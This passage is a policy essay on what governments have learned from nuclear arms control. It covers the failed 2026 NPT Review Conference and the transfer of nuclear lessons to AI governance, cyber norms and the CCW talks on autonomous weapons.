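Each of these explanations requires somebody else to change. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) offers a more detached one. All three conferences became deadlocked over a single regional issue, so Goodman thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they can't ignore them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives similar advice and recalls the 1985 conference, when Washington and Moscow set aside their quarrels to reach consensus. A drafting device also helped in 1985. Diplomats could not agree on a test ban, so they wrote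 that the conference "except for certain States" regretted the lack of a treaty, and then recorded the dissenting view.

This advice would be hard to follow in Iran's case. A conference that reviews compliance with the NPT can hardly ignore the most serious current dispute about compliance, or the bombing of plants under IAEA safeguards. The dispute over Iran may also have concealed a wider one over disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their arsenals and their reliance on nuclear weapons. The final version called on them only to hold a "constructive dialogue", not to negotiate. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming the failure on one reference to Iran hides how little the draft contained, and Elbahtimy noticed that many of the treaty's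 traditional supporters no longer cared whether the draft passed. The text probably did fail on 22 May because of the argument over Iran, but the argument over disarmament explains why so few governments fought to save it.

### Deterrence or luck?

The dispute over disarmament rests on a disagreement about what the years since 1945 have taught. When states adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that they would never join it, arguing that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The nuclear powers have kept to this view. *Death by a Thousand Red Lines*, an account of the 2022 review conference by the Canadian campaigning organisation Project Ploughshares, describes them stressing that deterrence was central to their security and that committing to a disarmament schedule was impossible.

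The governments behind the ban see the same decades as a series of lucky escapes. They developed this view at three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in Mexico in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the first two, and of the five only the United States and Britain sent official delegations to the third. In Oslo most of the evidence concerned what a detonation would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. The later meetings added accidents and false alarms. If no one can deal with the consequences of a detonation, and one could happen by accident or mistake for as long as the weapons exist, better safety procedures are not enough. In Vienna, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" that left nuclear weapons without a ban like those on biological and chemical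 weapons. More than a hundred governments eventually joined the pledge, and negotiations on the ban followed in 2017.

An accident in January 1961 shows how the same facts can support both readings. An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In 1969, a safety engineer at a weapons laboratory reviewed the case and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion in one of the bombs. A defender of deterrence can argue that the switch worked and that engineers have since designed much safer bombs, while a supporter of the ban can argue that the other safety devices did not prevent anything and that nobody should rely on one switch.

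The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is either 1 per cent a year or a tenth of that, and the same every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war is then 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent, at the higher risk, and 0.999^81, or about 92 per cent, at the lower. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely if the risk is low. An official who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour the lower risk by about two to one, while one who began by favouring the higher risk by nine to one should still favour it by more than four to one. Two reasonable officials can therefore learn from the same history and still disagree because they started from different beliefs. More evidence about near-accidents would help, but militaries keep much of it secret. In *The Limits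 of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that American nuclear commands had often learned little from their own close calls, partly because the officers who reported on them had reason to play them down.

The two camps now hold much of their discussion separately. The parties to the ban treaty held their first review conference in late 2026, and Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts nine decisions by consensus. Agreement is easier when no nuclear-armed state is present, but then no participant has to answer the case for deterrence. Meanwhile, Wan observes that some states without nuclear weapons are relying more on those of their allies. According to InDepthNews, the American delegation told the others at the close of the NPT conference, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

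### Learning to gain an advantage

A government may also learn to use arms control to compete. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024), Péczeli writes that great powers have often used agreements to codify their advantages and keep their technological lead. The historian John Maurer gives a detailed example in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), his study of how President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger approached the first strategic arms talks.

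In 1969 the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, while the US Congress was reluctant to pay for more. But the United States was ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could hit different targets. A freeze on launchers that left warheads unlimited therefore suited Washington, and the Interim Agreement of 1972 provided one. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, which looked like a Soviet victory. However, the United States went on to put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, for a total of 1,650 warheads that still counted as 550 launchers.

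The advantage didn't last, because Soviet missiles were larger. By the late 1970s some of them carried up to ten warheads, enough to make American officials fear that they could destroy U.S. missile silos. Kissinger admitted in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had missiles with multiple warheads. By Nye's standard, he and Nixon had been good at simple learning, since they found a clever means to an existing goal. They had not asked whether the goal would make the country safer once the Soviets caught up.

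Weaker states have learned to expect this kind of treatment. Pakistan suspects that a fissile material treaty would lock in India's lead, much as Chinese strategists in Wu's account think the test ban locked in America's. The nuclear powers' proposals at the 2026 conference met the same suspicion. The United States wanted talks among all five recognised nuclear powers, which would bring in China while its arsenal is growing. China's chief disarmament official, Sun Xiaobo, said that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in the talks. Russia offered to keep to the expired New START limits for another year, which would restrain the United States and Russia but not China. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, worries that the American proposal could lead to no action, because it was so vague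 and because talks among five countries with such different arsenals would be so complicated.

States can reach agreements even when each is seeking an advantage. Generals and senators are more likely to accept a treaty that benefits their own side, and Péczeli thinks governments should design limits that allow competition but rule out its most dangerous forms. She cites a proposal from researchers at the Carnegie Endowment under which the United States, Russia and China would keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which give warning of a missile attack. This would give each country time to react if a foreign satellite approached. But even fair proposals fail when every government assumes that a rival's proposal must contain a trick.

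### Forgetting how it was done

Since New START expired in February 2026, there have been no agreed limits on American and Russian strategic forces, for the first time since 1972. Practical knowledge of how to carry out inspections had begun to fade earlier. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections under the treaty before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The written procedures survive and future negotiators can copy them, but they are a poor guide to handling disputes during an inspection, such as when a base commander insists that a cover cannot come off a missile.

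There was also a 14-month gap between the expiry of START I in December 2009 and the start of New START, but most of the inspectors were still in their jobs and quickly went back to work. The present gap in inspections has lasted more than six and a half years, and no talks are under way to end it. Governments also lose knowledge when they close the offices that hold it. In 1999 the United States abolished its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and moved its work into the State Department, where arms control competed with the department's other work for staff and attention.

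The generation that negotiated the early treaties is nearly gone. Before the Russian head of delegation, Andrey Belousov, spoke in Moscow in June 2026 about the NPT conference, his audience stood in silence for Yuri Nazarkin, the Soviet negotiator and historian of the strategic arms talks, who had died that year at about 94 (PIR Center, 2026). Experience of a successful NPT conference is also disappearing. The parties last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010, and by the next conference, 21 years later, hardly any delegate will have seen that happen.

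Courses and simulations can replace some of this experience, and diplomats have recovered from a long break before. *The 2010 NPT Review Conference* (2011) notes that the 2010 document was the first of its kind in a decade. Institutions are much harder to recover. *Risky Business*, from NTI, the Washington foundation that helped launch the partnership on disarmament verification, warns that the political conditions that produced the NPT no longer exist, and that its norms and institutions would be extraordinarily difficult to rebuild.

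### Does a failed conference prove that nothing was learned?

Before the 2026 conference, Andreas Persbo, who directs a research programme in Vienna, cautioned against treating such meetings as "fatal moments of truth". He argued, in a discussion reported in Open Nuclear Network's *ONN–Diplomatic Academy Vienna Dialogue*, that legal obligations, institutions and safeguards continue even when diplomats fail to agree on a document. So far he has been right. After May 2026, IAEA inspectors kept working in most of the world, the monitoring stations for the test ban kept sending data, and no state left the NPT.

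Belousov told his Moscow audience that the lack of a final document in 2026 was no "tragedy". Russia had blocked the previous one, so he had reason to play down the loss. At the same seminar, Vladimir Orlov, the PIR Center's founder, recalled that the 1995 conference, often considered the treaty's greatest success, also ended without a final document. But in 1995 the parties extended the NPT indefinitely and adopted principles for disarmament and non-proliferation, while in 2026 they agreed on little more than a calendar.

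Elbahtimy calls the view that the treaty can manage without an agreed document "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty draws its strength from its members' continued willingness to invest in it, and that three consecutive failures to agree on a document show that members no longer agree on what the treaty is for. Do himself called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Continuing obligations are also evidence of old learning rather than new. Inspectors take dust samples today because governments learned from Iraq in the 1990s, and would do so whatever happened in New York.

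Some signs of newer learning survived the conference. Wan saw constructive work during the review cycle on how nuclear powers should report on their arsenals and how to prevent misunderstandings from causing a war. The American delegation tried to remove support for the test ban from the draft, but a large majority made it back down. The day before the conference ended, the United States, Britain and France jointly endorsed measures to detect nuclear tests of any size. None of this shows that officials changed their beliefs, and American support for better detection may partly stem from Washington's accusation that China secretly conducted a nuclear test in 2020.

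An agreed document would not have shown learning either. In 2010 the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions by consensus. A policy brief by CIRGOM, at Université Laval, finds that the plans from successful conferences remain largely unimplemented, especially on disarmament. Delegations can agree on a text because they have learned something, or because agreeing has no consequences for them. The last draft of 2026 would have had the nuclear powers present national reports at the next conference and discuss them with the other parties. Any of the five could still do so in 2031 without being required to, which would be better evidence of learning than another plan.

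## When does a nuclear lesson hold for another technology?

Nuclear diplomats still disagree about what to learn from eighty years of experience, but people who want to govern artificial intelligence are already borrowing from it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have pointed to the IAEA as a model. Transfer, the use of a lesson from one technology to govern another, can fail because the lesson was wrong. It can also fail when the lesson was right about nuclear weapons, but for reasons that don't apply to other technologies.

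### How leaders choose a precedent

Political scientist Richard Neustadt and historian Ernest May taught a Harvard course for mid-career officials. They noticed that their students knew little history but constantly appealed to it. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) collects cases in which American governments used the past well or badly.

In one case involving arms control, a senator told President Carter in July 1979 of rumours that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba, and satellite photographs confirmed them. Carter had just signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and needed the Senate's consent. Another senator, who faced a hard re-election, demanded that the troops leave at once. According to the review of the book in The New York Review of Books, officials then discovered that the troops had almost certainly been in Cuba since 1962, when President Kennedy had let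 the matter drop, and that the intelligence agencies had forgotten this. By then the treaty had been delayed for months and had lost many supporters, and Carter gave up on it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

Neustadt and May wanted an official facing a new problem to start by writing down what she knows, what is unclear and what she is only presuming. When somebody offers a historical parallel, she should list the similarities and differences between the two situations. May's rule, which the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* repeats, was that anyone who can't name at least three of each should consult a historian. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes another of Neustadt and May's exercises, which is to ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

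A determined adviser can easily rig such a list. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, sent him nine pages comparing the American position in Vietnam with that of France in 1954. Bundy found many differences and almost no similarities. France had half a million troops in a war that was unpopular at home, while the United States had made only a small commitment and its voters had just elected Johnson. But Bundy was comparing the start of one war with the end of another. If he had looked at France in 1950, or asked where the United States might be in 1968, his list would have looked very different.

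In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the same decisions, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that Johnson and his advisers tended to choose analogies by surface resemblance. Korea came to mind because, like Vietnam, it was a divided Asian country with a communist north and an anti-communist south. That resemblance was little guide to whether American troops could defeat a rebellion with deep local roots, which they had not faced in Korea on anything like that scale. Khong also found that the analogies helped shape the decisions and were not just used to justify choices made for other reasons. The memory of Korea helps explain both why Johnson intervened and why he escalated gradually, since China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border.

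Leaders have another reason to use historical analogies, whether or not the analogies fit. In an experiment reported in *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, analogies raised Americans' confidence in a leader's foreign policy decisions more than appeals to gut feeling did.

AI and nuclear weapons have several striking surface similarities. Scientists who helped create each technology have warned about it, great powers compete over both, and some people fear that either could end civilisation. These similarities may be good reasons to take AI seriously, but they do not show whether an inspector could check compliance with a limit on it.

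### Forty-three attempts

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their references. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The 43 works fell into four problem areas.

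| Problem area | Nuclear experience examined | One lesson that researchers drew for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control | Don't count on secrecy to buy time for safety work, because Soviet spies got into the American bomb project |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence and arms races | Rivals may restrain themselves if each can damage the other's AI infrastructure |
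| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT and missile treaties | Limit things that inspectors can check |
| Domestic safety regulation | The regulation of nuclear power and the law on compensation for accidents | Make developers show in advance that risks stay below a set level |

Researchers compare AI with nuclear weapons to find concepts, warnings, and precedents for bold proposals. Critics often object that the two are too different to compare, but Hatz replies that these uses don't require them to be closely alike.

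Her example of a borrowed concept is "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from mutual assured destruction. In their scheme, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Other researchers combined the theory of nuclear arms races with economists' models of patent races. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

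The warnings come largely from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. Moscow rejected it, and some of the researchers in the review conclude that it looked like a way to make the American lead permanent. They advise against AI proposals that would make the current leader's advantage permanent. But the plan is also a useful precedent, because people in power seriously considered giving up national control of nuclear weapons. A proposal for international control of advanced AI is therefore not absurd merely because it is radical.

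Hatz is right that these uses need less similarity than copying an institution would, but some need more than others. A precedent for boldness needs hardly any, because it only gets a proposal discussed and doesn't show that the proposal would work. A warning needs more, because anyone who says that an AI plan will fail as the Baruch Plan did is claiming that it will fail for the same reason. Historians also blame the Baruch Plan's failure on the emerging Cold War, secrecy and American domestic politics. If those other causes mattered more than the American lead, a fairer plan might have failed too.

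Concepts borrowed from nuclear strategy can carry hidden assumptions. Deterrence, for example, depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has. Even that was uncertain at first, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test in August 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether it came from a bomb, and President Truman seems to have doubted it for years. Panda thinks an AI breakthrough could be even harder to recognise from outside. Yet a government that threatens to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project needs to know that the project exists and how far it has progressed.

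Hatz's selection also limits what her review can prove. She left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case, which probably excluded many of the people who think it worthless, although she cites several critics separately. Her review shows well how researchers use the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether their advice is good, and governments have tried very little of it. She notes that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's principles for AI drew on other models, such as product safety law.

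### The case against the comparison

The most common objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear warhead has one function, while a single AI model can write software, tutor a child and help to plan an air raid. Hatz cites critics who make this objection, including Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*. AI Frontiers calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the analogy for the same reason.

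Panda objects more specifically to comparing computer chips with bomb material. In practice, only two materials can be used for the core of a nuclear weapon, one of which hardly occurs in nature, and physicists could work out roughly how much of each a bomb needs. The IAEA can therefore base its inspections on a figure of 8 kg of plutonium. Nobody can give a similar figure for the computing power that makes an AI system dangerous, because its data, training method and design matter too.

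Private companies also build most advanced AI, whereas governments have always controlled nuclear weapons programmes. Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs thinks this affects the experts too. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), he finds that networks of AI specialists are more closely tied to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments were. He adds that many AI systems are fairly easy to copy once somebody has paid to develop them.

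Critics also doubt that governments will agree on the danger of AI. After Hiroshima, no government could dispute what an atomic bomb did. Panda suggests that AI may never have such a moment and may instead change the world gradually, as electricity and aviation did. He considers this one of the strongest reasons not to "over-learn" from the early nuclear age.

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 60 specialists together in Washington to discuss the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. They found it useful but incomplete, and doubted that anyone could create an AI equivalent of the whole non-proliferation system. They also complained that debates become unproductive when people treat "AI" as one thing. This suggests that the general-purpose objection is strong against a single treaty on all AI but much weaker against a ban on letting software launch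 nuclear weapons, because that ban is very narrow.

Listing the differences between nuclear technology and AI can mislead, just as listing the similarities can, because a difference counts against a lesson only if it removes something that made the lesson true. For example, the fact that AI consists largely of software matters a great deal for efforts to count it but hardly at all for an emergency telephone line between two governments.

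It is often hard to say what caused a nuclear outcome, because there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. Hatz reports this problem from two of the studies she reviewed. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Supporters of the NPT give the treaty much of the credit, but American alliances, pressure from Washington and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, at about the time the United States was pressing it to give up a secret weapons programme, so it is very hard to tell how much the treaty itself contributed. Anyone who recommends an NPT for AI is making an assumption about how much the original treaty achieved.

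### Checking the causes

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, spent thirty years on this difficulty. In *Knowledge for Statecraft*, George (1999) called it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case. He admired Neustadt and May for warning against reliance on one analogy, but thought they had not explained how to derive a sound lesson from many cases. He asked the same questions of every case of a strategy, such as deterrence, to work out when it tended to succeed or fail. This gave conditional lessons, such as "this works if the other side can see what you are doing", which he thought far more useful to a policymaker than a broad statement of how often something works.

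There may have been only one nuclear age, but it contains many smaller cases. Inspectors succeeded in some countries and failed in others, and only some groups of experts influenced a treaty. Comparing these cases helps to show which of the conditions present affected the outcome.

George's approach suggests a way to test a proposed transfer. The analyst first states the nuclear result narrowly enough to test, for example "seismologists from hostile countries agreed on a monitoring network" rather than "arms control worked." The analyst then identifies the conditions that produced the result and looks for nuclear cases in which one of them was missing. The next step is to ask whether each condition holds in the new field, framing the question so that the answer could be no. If a condition doesn't hold, the lesson fails unless something else serves the same function.

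This is stricter than listing similarities, because a result usually needs several conditions to hold at once. For example, if a result depends on five independent conditions, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding in the new field, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

### A standing group for AI?

The proposal for a permanent group of scientists to work out how states could verify limits on AI is a fair case for applying this test. It is modelled on the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban, and the aim is to repeat what they achieved. Experts from rival states designed, tested and agreed on a monitoring system before their governments were ready to use it. The table lists the conditions that seem to have mattered most, with a judgement on whether each holds for AI.

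| What helped the seismologists | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes gave every country practice data | Partly: anyone can study models that developers publish, but companies decide who may examine the rest |
| Sharing recordings gave away few secrets | Often not: detailed tests can expose a company's methods or a military capability |
| The thing they had to detect stayed the same | No: developers keep changing how they build and run AI systems |
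| Most of the experts and stations belonged to governments or public institutes | No: much of the expertise and equipment is in private companies |
| They could leave accusations of cheating to governments | Yes, if governments write the mandate that way |
| At least one rich government paid for much of the work | Possible, but no government has to |

Secrecy is probably the greatest obstacle. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that a simple idea can pass between rivals fairly easily, but that sharing a complex technology takes close technical cooperation, during which each side risks exposing sensitive information. The seismologists faced less of this risk, because a recording of an earthquake in Chile reveals almost nothing about anyone's weapons. An AI group could start with models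 that developers have already published, much as the seismologists started with short summaries and left full recordings for later. That would give its members practice, though on systems less sensitive than the ones a treaty would probably cover.

AI changes too quickly for the seismologists' timetable to be a good model. The seismologists could leave seven years between two worldwide tests because an underground explosion shook the ground in the same way in 1991 as in 1984. An AI group that took seven years to revise a test would be revising it for systems that nobody used any more. It would have to work in cycles of months and concentrate on whatever changes slowly.

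The transfer could still work on a shorter timetable, since the test ban's other monitoring networks had no such long preparation. It might also work under private ownership if governments nominate company engineers to the group or require companies to cooperate, but those engineers would be judging methods that could restrict their own employers.

By this reckoning, the seismologists' example supports setting up a standing group with a narrow technical mandate, but not expecting it to have a working system ready when governments want one. An experiment could improve on this guess at modest cost. American and Chinese laboratories could separately test the same published model, using an agreed procedure, and compare their results. If the results were very different, the laboratories would be in roughly the same position as the seismologists' four data centres after the 1991 test. If they could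 not even agree on a procedure, the case for a larger group would be much weaker.

### Cyber security as an earlier trial

Diplomats and scholars have already tried to apply nuclear lessons to cyber security, another digital technology. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) returned to nuclear learning, the subject of his 1987 article, and accepted that the two technologies differ greatly. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while the victim of a cyber intrusion may not notice it for months or know who was behind it. Cyber attackers also need far less money, and private companies run most of the networks.

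Most of the lessons Nye drew therefore concerned how governments learn. They make strategy for a new technology before they have much experience with it. They learn at different speeds about different problems, and rivals can come to share beliefs without cooperating. He also advised great powers to begin with agreements that restrain third parties, because both sides benefit, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done with the NPT.

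The UN's record on cybersecurity allows a rough check. Russia raised the subject in the General Assembly in 1998, and the Assembly gave it to groups of governmental experts, a kind of body it also uses for nuclear questions. The first group failed to agree on a report in 2005. In 2013 a later group, with experts from 15 states including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 states added 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage critical infrastructure on which another country's public depends. The next group broke up in 2017, largely over how the law on self-defence and countermeasures applies to cyberattacks.

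The General Assembly then created two rival bodies. The United States backed a sixth group of experts, and Russia proposed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. In 2021 both adopted, by consensus, reports that upheld the 2015 norms. A second open-ended working group launched a directory in 2024 so that officials in different countries could contact one another during an incident. In July 2025 that group agreed by consensus to replace itself with a permanent forum from 2026.

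This is more than the Conference on Disarmament has agreed on in thirty years, but it has affected texts much more than behaviour. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed on the norm against attacking infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, and a Russian expert had belonged to the group that wrote the norm. The case supports Nye's point that states can share beliefs without cooperating, although it is doubtful that they shared this one.

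Nye's advice about third parties had mixed results. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime without a vote, although Western governments had opposed starting the negotiations five years earlier. The convention is formally the kind of agreement Nye had in mind, but one condition behind the NPT is weaker here. Washington and Moscow could restrain the spread of the bomb because the countries that might acquire it were clearly separate from themselves. Some governments protect or employ criminal hackers, so a treaty against third parties is partly aimed at people who help them.

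Deterrence was the nuclear lesson that transferred worst. Nye (2016) wrote in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that analogies with nuclear deterrence mislead, because nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack and no government expects to prevent every cyberattack. He thought states could still discourage some attacks in other ways, such as by improving their defences or relying on ties that would make an attack harm the attacker too.

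Crisis communication transferred most directly. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through the centres they had set up in the 1980s to exchange notices about missile launches. The original condition, a shared fear that one side might misread an accident as an attack, also held for computer networks. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The channel served its purpose of delivering the message quickly, but it gave Washington no way to make Moscow admit anything.

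The nuclear lessons that held in cyberspace were mostly about governments and their diplomats, who behave in much the same way whatever the subject. The lessons that failed depended on features of nuclear weapons, which are hard to build, can be counted and cannot be used unnoticed. None of the UN reports assigns any body to establish who broke a norm, and the experts had no instrument to offer such a body that could detect violations the way a seismometer detects nuclear tests.

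## What have talks on military AI taken from nuclear diplomacy?

Diplomats have also brought habits from nuclear diplomacy into talks on military AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft a text, without settling its legal status. Governments have talked far less about AI in nuclear command (the people and systems that warn of an attack and pass on a launch order), and have mostly made short public promises about it.

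### Which weapons count?

The parties held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For several years its members disagreed about how to define the weapons they were discussing. Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's wider intent, which no existing weapon could do. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed what people expected of them. It also said that year that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Under its own definition, China would have given up very little, because few armies would want a weapon they could not stop.

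Governments had a similar incentive in the 1958 test ban talks, when each side preferred the estimate of how many earthquakes occur that suited its position on inspections. Seismologists could eventually settle that question with better records, but no measurement can show where autonomy begins.

On 4 September 2026, the expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the particular target and the moment, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The description would therefore exclude a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked, but include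 a drone that circles over a road and chooses which lorry to attack.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari found several problems with this wording. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In Sari's example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording clearly excluded the station. The new wording is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third unit may fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon might then need the legal review that many states must carry out on new weapons.

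The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, with good reason. If delegations accepted the new phrase because each could read it differently, they will repeat the argument when they draft rules that depend on it.

### What does the person have to do?

In 2013 the campaigning organisation Article 36 proposed getting around the problem of definition by requiring "meaningful human control" over each attack. The operator must know how the weapon behaves and where it is going, and must be able to intervene in time; just switching it on is not enough. Many governments took up Article 36's phrase, but the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", from a 2012 Pentagon directive. That wording lets a commander decide that in some situations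 the appropriate level is low.

Later drafts merged the two into "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegates were still debating what that meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later Russia accepted that human control was important but said each state should choose its own forms and methods.

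The text agreed in September 2026 is more practical than any of these phrases. 日本時事新聞 reports that states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and that responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. States should also set suitable limits on target types, operating time and operating area, and be able to shut the weapons down where feasible. They should guard against biased data and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

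A military lawyer can apply these points to a real weapon by asking how long it will fly and over how large an area. But the text contains no figures, so one army may decide that ten minutes over an empty sea is suitable, and another may decide that two days over a city is. The IAEA's standard of 8 kg of plutonium is crude, but it is the same for everyone.

### The chair's text

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could become either a treaty or voluntary guidelines. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped the group would finish a year early, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In den Bosch circulated a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that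 the draft had helped delegations move from political positions to legal, military and technical detail, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opened with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Nuclear negotiators often use this rule too, because it lets a delegate make a concession without being held to it if the rest of the deal falls through, but it also lets any government reopen the whole text on the last day.

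In January 2026, before the final session, participants complained that the draft was missing previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep several prohibitions still in the draft for the final session, and also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Austria told the preparatory meeting that in the last week of talks a few delegations demanded large changes and the group deleted important paragraphs.

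According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later complained that the group had done little more than confirm general principles of the law of war, and that a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), was also disappointed by the report but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. So the chair's method produced the first substantive agreed text in years, but the consensus rule removed most of the proposed restrictions.

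### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, had to decide what to do with this text and had several proposals for the group's next mandate.

| Proposal | What the group would write | When | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol, binding on states that join it | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
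| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee dealing with the issue | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An "instrument", with its legal status left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text as the technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used well, could make attacks safer for civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia said that the law of war already covered these weapons. Most of the other governments thought that this law was not written with automated targeting in mind, Jurist reports. The seven states wanted delegates to settle their remaining differences during negotiations, because otherwise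 they would only repeat the same discussion.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and first voted against one in 2025, after a new administration took office. The change of administration explains this shift better than anything American diplomats might have learned in Geneva.

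Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Løvold wants a treaty and relies partly on unnamed delegates, but the sequence of drafts is still informative. By Thursday evening the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant. After midnight it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen required the group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and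 restrictions.

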